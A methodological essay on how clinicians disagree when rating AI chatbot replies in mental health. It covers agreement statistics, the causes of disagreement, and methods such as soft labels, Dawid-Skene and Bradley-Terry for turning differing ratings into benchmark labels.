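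Agreement tends to be lower when clinicians judge how good a reply is than when they make a diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists had an ICC of 0.27, and HealthBench's figure was 0.36. Psychiatrists making a diagnosis can follow a manual that specifies which symptoms count, for how long and in what combination, but no manual states how soon a chatbot should bring up a crisis line or how much reassurance is too much.

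OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations in ChatGPT, published on October 27, 2025, are harder to place. As the first section mentioned, its psychiatrists and psychologists agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability but gives no kappa, and does not state how many clinicians rated each response or what share of responses they found desirable. That share makes a great deal of difference:

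| Share of responses marked desirable | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

OpenAI's clinicians may have agreed somewhat better than HealthBench's physicians, or barely better than chance. A share near 80% is less likely because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these reviews, but the newer model may have come close.

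The uncertainty matters less for OpenAI's main result. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. Random disagreement between raters usually makes two models look more alike than they are, so it is unlikely to have produced a difference that large. This holds only if the clinicians did not know which model they were rating, since a shared preference for the newer one would not be random. The individual labels are less reliable, because with raw agreement between 70% and 80%, about one response in four would have received a different label from a different clinician.

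### What to report

Readers could have calculated OpenAI's kappa if the company had published how often clinicians chose each label. Teams should therefore report raw agreement and label frequencies alongside any coefficient. They should also name the coefficient and its version, and state how many clinicians rated each case.

If one label is rare and serious, it needs its own agreement figure. A simple one is the chance that, when one clinician uses the label, the other does too:

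agreement on a label = 2 × cases where both used it ÷ (2 × cases where both used it + cases where only one did)

For the strong model's replies, agreement on "unsafe" is 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 50%, and agreement on "safe" is 188 ÷ (188 + 4) = 98%. These two figures describe the psychiatrists' labelling much better than the overall agreement of 96% or the kappa of 0.48.

Every coefficient also needs a confidence interval. One common method is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the original cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient each time. The spread of the results shows how much the coefficient depends on which cases were included. With only six flagged replies, the interval around the 0.48 would cover most of the range from 0 to 1. The DSM-5 researchers set a limit in advance and declined to interpret any kappa whose 95% interval was wider than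 0.5. One site had a kappa of 0.77 for non-suicidal self-injury in young people, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.99. At another site with enough patients, kappa for the same diagnosis was −0.03.

Researchers should report agreement by criterion and by topic, because a pooled figure can hide a criterion on which clinicians agree no more than chance would predict. For a mental-health dataset, they should report agreement on suicide risk separately, even if the confidence interval is wide.

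Finally, agreement figures should come from labels that clinicians gave before they discussed the cases. Sun and colleagues' psychiatrists labelled the records independently, then settled their differences in meetings. Once clinicians have settled every case, their agreement is 100%, however much they disagreed at first.

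## Finding out why clinicians disagree

Agreement coefficients measure how much clinicians disagree, but the remedy depends on why they disagree. If a clinician skipped a line, the remedy is more careful reading rather than a reworded criterion, but careful reading won't resolve a disagreement between clinicians who want different things from a chatbot.

Suppose a model answers the sertraline message with "Restlessness is common in the first week. Try to keep going, and talk to your prescriber about it." One psychiatrist marks the criterion "Advises contacting the prescriber or a pharmacist promptly, before stopping" as met, and another marks it as not met. The second psychiatrist may have made a slip, such as missing the last few words. The criterion may be unclear, because nobody defined "promptly". Information about the patient may be missing, so that one psychiatrist pictured a 19-year-old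 living alone and the other a 45-year-old who has taken sertraline before. Even a clinician who knows all the facts may be uncertain how soon someone this restless needs attention. Or the psychiatrists may have different views of good care. One may want a chatbot to refer people to a clinician whenever medication comes up, while the other fears that constant referrals make anxious people more anxious.

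The two labels look the same in all five situations, so a team needs further evidence to tell them apart.

| Cause | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Slip | The clinician gives a different label on an unannounced repeat, or withdraws the first one as soon as someone points to the missed words |
| Unclear criterion | Clinicians describe the reply in the same way but explain the criterion differently, and new wording raises agreement on fresh cases |
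| Missing information | Clinicians describe different patients, and adding the missing facts brings their labels together |
| Real clinical uncertainty | With the same full facts, clinicians are unsure and accept each other's labels as reasonable |
| Different views of good care | Each clinician is confident, gives the same reason across many cases and keeps the label after hearing the other side |

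### Level noise and pattern noise

Statistical studies usually classify disagreements by form, using terms popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to doctors. Level noise is a difference in average strictness, as when one psychiatrist scores every reply a point lower than a colleague. Pattern noise is a difference that depends on the case. In the paper's example, a doctor sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) because he once missed an important diagnosis in one. He would do the same next month, so this is stable pattern noise. Occasion noise comes from passing circumstances, as when he sends another patient home with a "muscle strain" because the clinic is running late.

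Occasion noise, the variation in one clinician's answers to the same case at different times, can be large. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey that asked surgeons about the same 19 test cases at different times. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. Not all of these changes were slips, since a surgeon may choose differently on another day when a decision is finely balanced. Repeated items therefore show how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency, but the team still has to ask the clinician why an answer changed.

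The pattern of disagreement is only a clue to its cause. A psychiatrist who believes chatbots should always refer people onwards will be stricter than colleagues on some or all replies, but so will one who has misunderstood a criterion.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues, whose low ICC appeared in the previous section, combined ratings with interviews to find out why clinicians disagreed. They wrote prompts about ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or punishing behaviour caused by ADHD, and varied their severity and directness. In the least direct version of one prompt, a person hints at a drinking problem by mentioning that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate". In the most direct version, they write that they are drinking far more than they used to. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered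 90 prompts, for a total of 360 answers.

Three psychiatrists rated every answer on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it. They had first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales, rating practice answers and discussing their differences. After the ratings, each gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. In the table, 5 is the best score on every scale, so a 5 for harm means the psychiatrist expected no harm.

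| Scale | ICC for one rater | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
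| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Agreement was poor on every scale. Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the ratings of each answer were from their average. This spread was widest for answers to prompts about hallucinations (0.602 points), followed by suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566), and narrowest for ADHD (0.461), although the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real but small (0.14 points, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26). They attribute it to different tolerances for risk, but it could also arise if the answers about suicide varied more in quality, since this would leave more room for ratings to differ.

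In the interviews, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe answer a failure if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed that advice suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another, and wanted chatbots to be explicit about their limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies that further calibration would not reconcile.

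### The boundaries scale

Their main example is the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, which covers how clearly an answer conveys the model's limits and when to seek professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%, while A's ratings ranged over 3, 4 and 5. In the interview, C explained that an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. (Jafari and colleagues add that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A had given a 4. Since C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, this adds little.)

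The two psychiatrists clearly held different views, but the wording of the scale probably lowered their agreement further. The scale defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which combines two separate faults. A 4 requires both a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither definition. C seems to have scored such answers on the missing disclaimer and A on the sensible referral, so each followed part of the rubric.

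A more precise rubric can settle the point in advance. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied a later version of VERA-MH, Spring Health's suicide-risk test. VERA-MH's rubric classes a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", so raters do not have to decide for themselves how much the omission matters. Six clinicians used a form with 30 defined items to rate 90 conversations on five dimensions, three clinicians per conversation. Their alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), far higher than any in Jafari and colleagues' study, even though every conversation came from a test of suicide risk.

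Clinicians also disagreed much less than in VERA-MH's first round. In that round, pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time, which the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* attributes to limited training and response options that were hard to tell apart. In the later study, the figure was 229 of 1,350 pairs, or 17%. The criteria were clearer by then, but the panel was also smaller, had more training, received feedback after every 30 conversations and rated different conversations. All six of its clinicians worked for Spring Health, so they may have shared habits that an outside panel would lack.

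The most common kind of remaining disagreement, at 27.5%, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two extremes of the scale. The scoring rule may explain this, because the most serious fault a clinician finds determines the whole rating for that dimension. Two clinicians with the same clinical views can therefore give opposite ratings if one of them overlooks a single harmful sentence.

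None of this fully refutes Jafari and colleagues. Psychiatrist C could apply VERA-MH's definition correctly and still believe that a missing reminder deserves a worse score. A precise rubric makes clinicians apply a rule consistently even if they disagree with it. The rule still has to be debated, but this can happen once, while the rubric is being written, and readers can then see which side won. With a vague scale, the same disagreement recurs in every rating and is hard to distinguish from carelessness.

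### Three outlooks or three people?

Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study cannot separate the effect of outlook from that of other differences between the psychiatrists. Psychiatrist A had four years of experience and treated children and adolescents, B had 13 years and treated adults, and C had eight years and treated both. Any of these differences, or temperament, could have affected their ratings. To show that outlook affects ratings, a study would need several psychiatrists with each outlook, and those who shared an outlook would have to agree with each other more than with the rest.

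The psychiatrists were interviewed after rating the answers, so they may have found reasons to fit the ratings they had already given. Jafari and colleagues recommend that clinicians state their framework before they start rating. The psychiatrists also rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves.

The interviews also contain evidence that clinicians disagreed because they lacked information about the user. Psychiatrist B had to imagine who was receiving each answer and told the interviewer, "I might imagine a different person than you do." C pointed out that nobody knew how isolated the user was or whom they could turn to. Jafari and colleagues treat this as a limit of rating single answers, but it is also a separate cause of disagreement. They could have tested it by adding a short description of the user to half of the prompts.

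Narrow score ranges also lowered the ICCs, for the reason given in the previous section. A's averages all lay between 3.8 and 4.5, C's harm ratings were close to the maximum, and C gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries. The ICCs would probably have been higher if the set had included some deliberately bad answers, even if the ratings of the existing answers had stayed the same.

Alpha for the boundaries scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as systematic disagreement worse than chance, with one rater scoring high when the others scored low. A constant difference in strictness can by itself make alpha negative. If one psychiatrist gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, the two ratings of each answer would differ by two points, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would match about half the time. Alpha would be about −1, even though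 the psychiatrists never disagreed about which answers were better. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, so the three psychiatrists had at least a weak tendency to favour the same answers.

A more serious problem is that Jafari and colleagues interpret the harm scales in a way that contradicts their own definitions. The methods section and the appendix both define 5 as the best score, and the appendix defines a 5 for severity as "No foreseeable harm". But when they discuss psychiatrist C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78, they treat high scores as meaning more harm. They conclude that C saw the answers as both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the others did, and they present this as evidence of a unified clinical framework.

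By the appendix's definitions, C rated the answers as safer than A or B did. C's ratings then describe answers that are very unlikely to hurt anyone but lack warmth and proper disclaimers, which is a coherent position but not the one in the paper. C was by far the strictest on empathy and boundaries, about level with B on correctness and relevance, and the most lenient on harm, so this is pattern noise more than level noise. B, whose main concern was engagement, gave lower safety scores than A, whose outlook the paper calls "safety-first".

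C may also have read the harm scales backwards, the same mistake that appears in the paper's discussion. This seems less likely, because the full definitions appeared beside every answer. Anyone with the individual ratings could check whether C tended to give high harm scores where A and B gave low ones. The discussion's mistake does not affect the ICCs, but it removes one of the main statistical arguments that C's ratings expressed a single philosophy.

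Jafari and colleagues also see a sign of different mental models in the correlation between each psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries, which was 0.90 for B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. C's low correlation is weak evidence, because a score that is nearly always 2 cannot correlate closely with another. B's high correlation does suggest that B based both scores on a general impression of each answer. The same may be true of the harm scales, because severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.91 across raters. The eight scales therefore provide fewer than eight independent tests of agreement.

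### What divides physicians in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for causes of disagreement in a much larger dataset, the HealthBench decisions used to calculate kappa in the previous section. They had no interviews, so they statistically modelled each "met" or "not met" decision using the physician's general strictness and the criterion's difficulty, and assigned everything else to a residual.

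Level noise, the variation between physicians in how often they marked criteria as met, was very small. Physician identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, which implies that a physician's rate typically differed from the average by about seven percentage points. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of cases with a disagreement changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

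The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation and the residual for 81.8%. The residual includes real differences between answers as well as noise, because the model has no term for the case, meaning the particular answer paired with the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas are therefore too broad in describing it as pattern noise plus occasion noise. Suppose every physician marks a reply that asks about suicidal thoughts as meeting the criterion and one that doesn't as failing it. The physicians agree perfectly, but the difference between the two labels still goes into the residual.

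The published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22.0% of the time. For yes/no labels, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.110, out of a total variance of 0.181. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for about 61% of the total variance, and differences between cases account for the other 39%. The criterion accounts for 15.8 points of that 39%, which leaves about 23% of the total for real differences between answers.

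| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Physician's general strictness | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual: real differences between answers | at least 23% |
| Residual: disagreement about the same answer | at most 59% |

The last two rows give limits because some of the variation attributed to the criterion may also be disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to have their own standard for each criterion, the criterion's share fell by half. This suggests about 8% of the variation comes from personal readings of particular criteria, roughly three times as much as from general strictness. Physicians who are about equally strict overall may still interpret "seeks enough context" differently.

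The best evidence on missing information comes from 8,526 cases in which other physicians had classified the conversation by consensus. Physicians split on 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty and 28.0% of those where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Where the only uncertainty was medical, and more information would not have resolved it, they split on 13.4%, about the same as with no uncertainty. In another set of classifications, physicians also split more often on cases that lacked sufficient context (35.3%) than on those that had it (25.8%).

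One possible reason that real medical uncertainty made no difference is that physicians who do not know which treatment is best can still agree that an answer should admit the doubt. The finding therefore applies to grading answers against criteria, and may not hold when clinicians have to choose a course of action themselves. If the evidence does not settle whether someone needs help today or next week, clinicians choosing between the two could easily disagree.

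The comparison also does not prove that missing context caused the extra disagreement. Conversations that lack information may be scored on harder criteria, such as whether the model asked the right question, and the analysis did not hold the criterion constant. A stronger test would add the missing facts to some of the conversations and have physicians grade new answers to both versions. The classifications explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of that variation has some other source.

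Borgohain and Mariathas tested many other explanations, but these accounted for little of the disagreement. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgement, but this and length together explained about 1% of the disagreement. A statistical model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than guessing. Slips could still be a cause, because no physician graded the same case twice and so their consistency could not be checked. To show how much slips could matter, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists rereading the same breast biopsies repeated their own reading of atypia only 53% of the time.

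### Why the two studies differ

The headline figures exaggerate how much more psychiatrists' ratings depend on personal standards than other physicians' do, because they measure different things. Jafari and colleagues' pooled ICC means that 27% of the variation came from real differences between answers, and the nearest equivalent for HealthBench is the 39% calculated above. HealthBench's 2.4% is the share due to physicians' strictness, so it should be compared with gaps such as the 1.7 points between raters A and C on boundaries. That gap is still far larger than anything typical of HealthBench's physicians, but HealthBench had 186 of them, while one unusual person can dominate a panel of three.

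The format of the labels explains part of the difference. On a five-point scale, a strict psychiatrist can rate every answer lower. With a yes/no criterion, strictness changes only the labels of borderline answers. But personal standards still affect yes/no labels if the question is vague. If a score of 4 or more on boundaries had counted as a pass, A would have passed at least 47% of the answers and C at most 8%. They would probably have agreed almost every time on "Does the answer state that it comes from an AI?" Several physicians also had to endorse each of HealthBench's consensus criteria for a conversation, which probably excluded many of the most disputed requirements.

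Two other studies help to show whether the disagreement comes from the rating format or the medical field. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians in internal and family medicine rated AI-written health summaries on several scales. The ICC for the average of all four was 0.653 for relevance, 0.416 for harm and −0.088 for whether the reasoning was justifiable. The equivalent figures for a single rater are about 0.32 for relevance and 0.15 for harm, close to the psychiatrists' 0.26 for relevance and their 0.16 and 0.19 for harm. This version of the ICC ignores constant differences in strictness between raters, so the physicians' agreement may have been even lower. Evidently, panels that use rating scales can disagree about this much in general medicine as well as in psychiatry.

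*K-Bench*, by contrast, combines mental-health conversations with a detailed rubric whose questions are mostly answered yes, partly or no. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 89.4% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on autonomy and boundaries, the subject on which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed most. These raw figures include some chance agreement because most models do well on most items. Agreement fell to 65.7% when clinicians had to judge how severe a person's suicide risk was. Most of these disagreements were between neighbouring levels, especially high and imminent risk.

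The format therefore seems to explain more of the contrast than the field does, although the studies also differ in their panels, training and material. Mental health probably still adds some disagreement. K-Bench's clinicians agreed on 98.8% of the items about clinical judgement in conversations involving suicide risk, so they had little trouble telling whether a chatbot had done what the rubric required. They found it much harder to judge how much danger the person was in, because of missing information and real uncertainty as well as differences in the clinicians' outlook.

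### Sorting a panel's own disagreements

A team can investigate its own disagreements without a large study. For the sertraline project, it could pick 40 replies on which two psychiatrists differed. Each psychiatrist would write down the sentence that decided their label, the patient they had pictured and how sure they were. They would then read the other's note with the name removed, because a junior psychiatrist may otherwise concede to a senior one. After reading it, they would say whether they had made a mistake, read the criterion differently, pictured a different patient, found both labels reasonable or still thought the other label wrong. Jafari and colleagues rightly worry that long discussions can produce conformity, so the team should keep the original labels even if the psychiatrists change their minds.

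If many notes describe different patients, the team can test whether missing information is the cause of the disagreement. It could write a second version of the message in which the person adds that they are 34, take no other medicines and have had no thoughts of suicide. One group of psychiatrists would label replies to the original message, and another would label replies to the longer one. Higher agreement on the longer version would support this explanation if the two sets of replies were similar in quality.

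But the team should not necessarily keep the longer version. The psychiatrist who wrote the message left those details out on purpose. Adding them would make the labels more consistent but remove the main thing the case was meant to test. A better solution is to keep the original message and tell the raters to judge each reply as advice to someone whose age, medicines and thoughts of suicide are unknown.

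## Turning differing ratings into labels

Clinicians will still differ on some cases, however carefully a team investigates their disagreements. The team can't score a model on those cases until it decides how to turn the differing ratings into a label.

### One case, five labels

Suppose five clinicians answer the multiple-choice question about the sertraline message: how soon should this person speak to a clinician? Three choose the next routine appointment, one chooses the same day and one chooses emergency care now.

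A majority vote gives "next routine appointment". The method is quick and easy to explain, but the label would be the same if all five raters had agreed.

To take a mean, the team numbers the options from 0 for "no need" to 3 for "emergency care now". The mean is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 5 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, "the same day", though only one clinician chose that. The team also has to treat the options as evenly spaced, and changing one rating by one step can change the label. If the clinician who chose emergency care had chosen the same day, the mean would be 1.4 and the label would be the routine appointment.

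The team could instead ask the five to discuss the case. The clinician who chose emergency care points out that nobody has asked this person about suicidal thoughts, and one of the majority admits skipping "I can't sit still". All five settle on "the same day". The discussion corrected a slip, but the team can't be sure whether the others changed their minds or just went along with the group.

Or the team could pass the answers to a senior psychiatrist, who chooses emergency care, having seen this kind of restlessness end badly. Another senior psychiatrist might have sided with the majority.

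A soft label records the share of clinicians who chose each option, which here is 60% for the routine appointment, 20% for the same day, 20% for emergency care and 0% for "no need". The simplest scoring rule gives a model credit equal to the share of clinicians who chose the same option. The table shows what three models would score on this case.

| Method | Label | Model answering "routine appointment" | Model answering "same day" | Model answering "emergency care" |
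|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Routine appointment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounded mean | Same day | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discussion | Same day | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Senior adjudicator | Emergency care | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft label | 60% / 20% / 20% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Giving credit by share still favours a model that always picks the most popular option. If a model can output probabilities, the Brier score makes better use of a soft label. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the clinicians' shares, so lower is better. If the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, a model that puts 100% on the routine appointment scores (1 − 0.6)² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24, while one that gives the three options 50%, 30% and 20% scores 0.02. Lamparth and colleagues suggest using MENTAT's labels this way, but they compared models on accuracy because probabilities aren't available for most closed models.

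### What published datasets do

Safe-Psych's senior psychiatrist settled most disagreements. Presacan and colleagues used a different rule for the earliest section that justified a diagnosis. If the two psychiatrists chose different sections, they used the earlier one. A model's diagnosis could therefore count as on time even if one of the psychiatrists thought it premature.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) used a lenient rule. Two clinicians reviewed each entry, and an answer was kept if at least one of them found nothing missing, irrelevant or invented in it. The reviewers disagreed about completeness on 116 entries, so requiring both to approve could have made the dataset noticeably smaller than its final 508 questions. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, let language models overrule physicians. It accepted physicians'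 corrections only if at least two of three models supported them, and dropped the 1,600 of 14,982 candidate questions that failed this vote. This catches physicians' mistakes, but it also removes cases in which the physicians were right and the models were wrong.

Discussion can give reproducible labels if all the raters can see the evidence. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels graded eye damage from diabetes and discussed their differences online until they agreed. Their grades matched those of a baseline panel with weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, of 0.92 to 0.96. A mental-health team could run the same check by splitting its panel in two and having each half discuss the same cases. If the halves reach different conclusions, the consensus labels depend on which clinicians took part.

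The choice of method can also change which model ranks first. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) tested image-recognition systems on chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The team points out that a majority vote treats an image that six of ten experts call positive the same as one that all ten call positive. With soft labels, the first image counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. Using soft labels lowered the scores and changed the leading system on several tasks. It also made the rankings more stable when the team resampled the annotations. The systems were small classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

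Dropping every disputed case avoids having to choose a label but makes the test easier. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) reports that an AI system's top three diagnoses included the right one in 82% of cases when three dermatologists had agreed on the diagnosis, and in 63% when all three had differed. For dermatologists tested on the same cases, the figure fell from 92% to 62%. In a second group of patients, the system's figure fell less, from 72% to 62%. Part of each drop probably comes from the labels, since the "right" diagnosis is doubtful when three specialists each gave a different one.

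### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

Majority votes and means count every clinician equally. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a model that gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and researchers still use it as a baseline. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, the model treats the true label of each case as a single hidden value. The model gives each rater a table of error rates, which lists the probability of each answer for each possible true label.

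Neither the true labels nor the raters' error rates are known at the start, so a computer estimates each in turn. It guesses the labels, for instance by majority vote, and works out how often each rater would be wrong if those guesses were right. It then recalculates the labels, giving less weight to raters with more errors, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

For a yes/no question, the error rates reduce to each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the question is whether the person in the sertraline message needs to speak to a clinician today. Three clinicians answer no and two answer yes. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, the odds of yes are the product, over all five clinicians, of:

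chance of that clinician's answer if the truth is yes ÷ chance of it if the truth is no

If the three have been careless and are right only 60% of the time, while the other two are right 95% of the time, the odds are (0.4 ÷ 0.6)³ × (0.95 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 107 to 1 in favour of the other two's label. The model is designed so that accurate clinicians can outweigh a less accurate majority.

Suppose instead that all five are careful, but two of them believe that anyone this restless on a new antidepressant should speak to someone today. In earlier cases, these two often answered yes when the other three answered no. The model counts those answers as false alarms and estimates a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50% for the pair, against 80% and 90% for the others. The odds of yes are then (0.2 ÷ 0.9)³ × (0.95 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 0.04. The final label therefore gives a probability of only about 4% that the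 person needed help today, although two of the five clinicians thought so.

The ratings alone can't distinguish a principled minority from a careless one, because both disagree with the majority. The model also assumes that raters err independently, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) states. Three clinicians who trained in the same department may share a blind spot, and the model would count their matching errors as three separate pieces of evidence.

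The model can also overfit small datasets. With four answer options, each rater's table contains 12 unknown numbers, so five raters have 60. If all five answered 28 triage questions, as many as MENTAT has, they would provide only 140 answers from which to estimate those numbers. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes simpler versions of the model, partly to reduce this overfitting. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) mentions an extension that allows a case to have several true labels. The original model best suits questions with a plain factual answer and many raters, such as whether a reply asks about other medicines.

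### How MENTAT turns ratings into probabilities

Lamparth and colleagues wanted labels for questions they had designed to have several plausible answers, so a model that assumes one hidden true answer would not have suited them. Eight experts rated the 57 triage and documentation questions, using a slider to score the validity of each of a question's five options from 0 to 100. They could rate several options highly. The software randomised the order of the options and the starting position of each slider, and experts had to move every slider before continuing.

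This produced 657 annotations, an average of 11.5 per question. Since there were only eight experts, some must have rated the same question more than once, so the annotations are not all separate opinions.

Lamparth and colleagues then converted the ratings into pairwise preferences. In each pair, the option the expert rated higher won, and ties produced no preference. Five options make ten pairs, so one annotation yields up to ten preferences. The conversion removes differences in how experts use the scale, because 90 against 70 and 40 against 20 both count as one win.

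The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams, turns such wins into strengths. Each option i has a strength β_i, and the probability that an expert prefers option i to option j is:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

Here is an invented example with two options for the sertraline message.

| Clinician | Same day | Next routine appointment | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
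| A | 80 | 40 | Same day |
| B | 70 | 60 | Same day |
| C | 90 | 30 | Same day |
| D | 50 | 60 | Routine appointment |
| E | 75 | 75 | None |

"Same day" wins three of four comparisons, so the best-fitting probability is 0.75. That requires a difference in strength of ln 3, or about 1.10. The strengths for a question must add up to zero, so they are +0.55 and −0.55. The softmax function turns these strengths into the final labels by dividing e^β for each option by the total for all options. It gives 1.73 ÷ (1.73 + 0.58) = 75% for "same day" and 25% for the routine appointment.

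MENTAT uses a hierarchical version, in which each expert a also has an offset γ_a and a slope α_a:

P(i preferred to j by expert a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(γ_a + α_a(β_i − β_j)))

The slope describes how sharply an expert separates options. With the strengths above and no offset, an expert with a slope of 2 would prefer "same day" 90% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 would prefer it 63% of the time. Fitting the model estimates all the strengths, offsets and slopes together from every question. Penalties keep the offsets near 0 and the slopes near 1, and fixed limits (−3 to 3 for offsets, 0.5 to 2 for slopes) prevent the model from using extreme values to fit contradictory ratings. The softmax then uses only the strengths.

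The offset is harder to justify. An expert with an offset of 0.5 who thinks two options equally good would have a 62% chance of preferring the first to the second and a 62% chance of preferring the second to the first, when the two chances should add up to 100%. Every expert had a positive offset, which Lamparth and colleagues interpret as a tendency to favour one option over all the others. The positive offsets could also result from listing the winner first in each comparison, since a positive offset would then make every result look more likely. In the two-option example, listing the winner first with a shared offset of 1 would lower the label for "same day" from 75% to 68%.

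Finally, one expert identified options that were objectively wrong, such as an incorrect billing code. Most questions had one or two. Lamparth and colleagues set the probabilities of these options to zero and rescaled the rest. If two of five options had a combined probability of 10%, for example, an option at 45% would rise to 50%. They also checked where the question writer's preferred answer ranked. It was always among the top three options with the hierarchical model, but not always with the ordinary one. This is modest support for the hierarchical model, because some of the writers were also raters.

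Converting the ratings to pairs also discards information that users of the labels might want. If every expert had rated "same day" at 71 and the routine appointment at 70, "same day" would win every comparison and its label would approach 100%, even though the experts thought the options nearly equal. Two good options rated 90 and 80 also look the same as two poor ones rated 20 and 10. A team that wants to know which answers are acceptable, as well as which is best, should therefore keep the original ratings too.

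### Consensus or a record of disagreement

Developers need a standard they can apply, and consensus gives them a settled label that is easy to score against and explain to a regulator. Reaching consensus also exposes mistakes, because clinicians who have to give reasons for their ratings often notice a line they missed. Storing every rating as a soft label keeps those mistakes and treats them as differences of opinion.

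Other researchers regard disagreement as information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty developed an approach called CrowdTruth. According to Jafari and colleagues, it is based on the idea that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, which is lost when the labels are reduced to one truth. Federico Cabitza, Valerio Basile and a colleague argued for preserving disagreement in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), and people who share this view are known as perspectivists. Jafari and colleagues apply the argument to psychiatrists, calling averaged labels "arithmetic compromises" that erase the philosophies behind the individual ratings. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 for its sensible referral and another gives it 2 for its missing disclaimer, the average of 3 reflects neither view, and a model trained towards it may satisfy neither psychiatrist.

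That objection is strongest against averaging. It is weaker against a discussion that ends in a written rule, because readers can see the rule and dispute it. Perspectivists also have to explain which disagreements to keep. The previous section showed that vague wording and missing information cause some disagreements, and a team should fix those problems instead of recording the disagreements they produce. Minority views can also be harmful. If one clinician in five would let the person halve their dose on their own, a soft label would give a model 20% credit for recommending it. MENTAT, which Lamparth and colleagues built to capture disagreement, still needed someone to rule out the wrong options.

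In practice, the two approaches suit different labels.

| What the label decides | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Whether a reply contains dangerous advice, such as changing a dose alone | A written rule that the panel has agreed, with a second look whenever one clinician raises a flag |
| Whether a reply mentions a particular fact | Majority vote, or Dawid and Skene's model with many raters |
| How soon someone needs care | Consensus on which answers are unacceptable, and a soft label for the rest |
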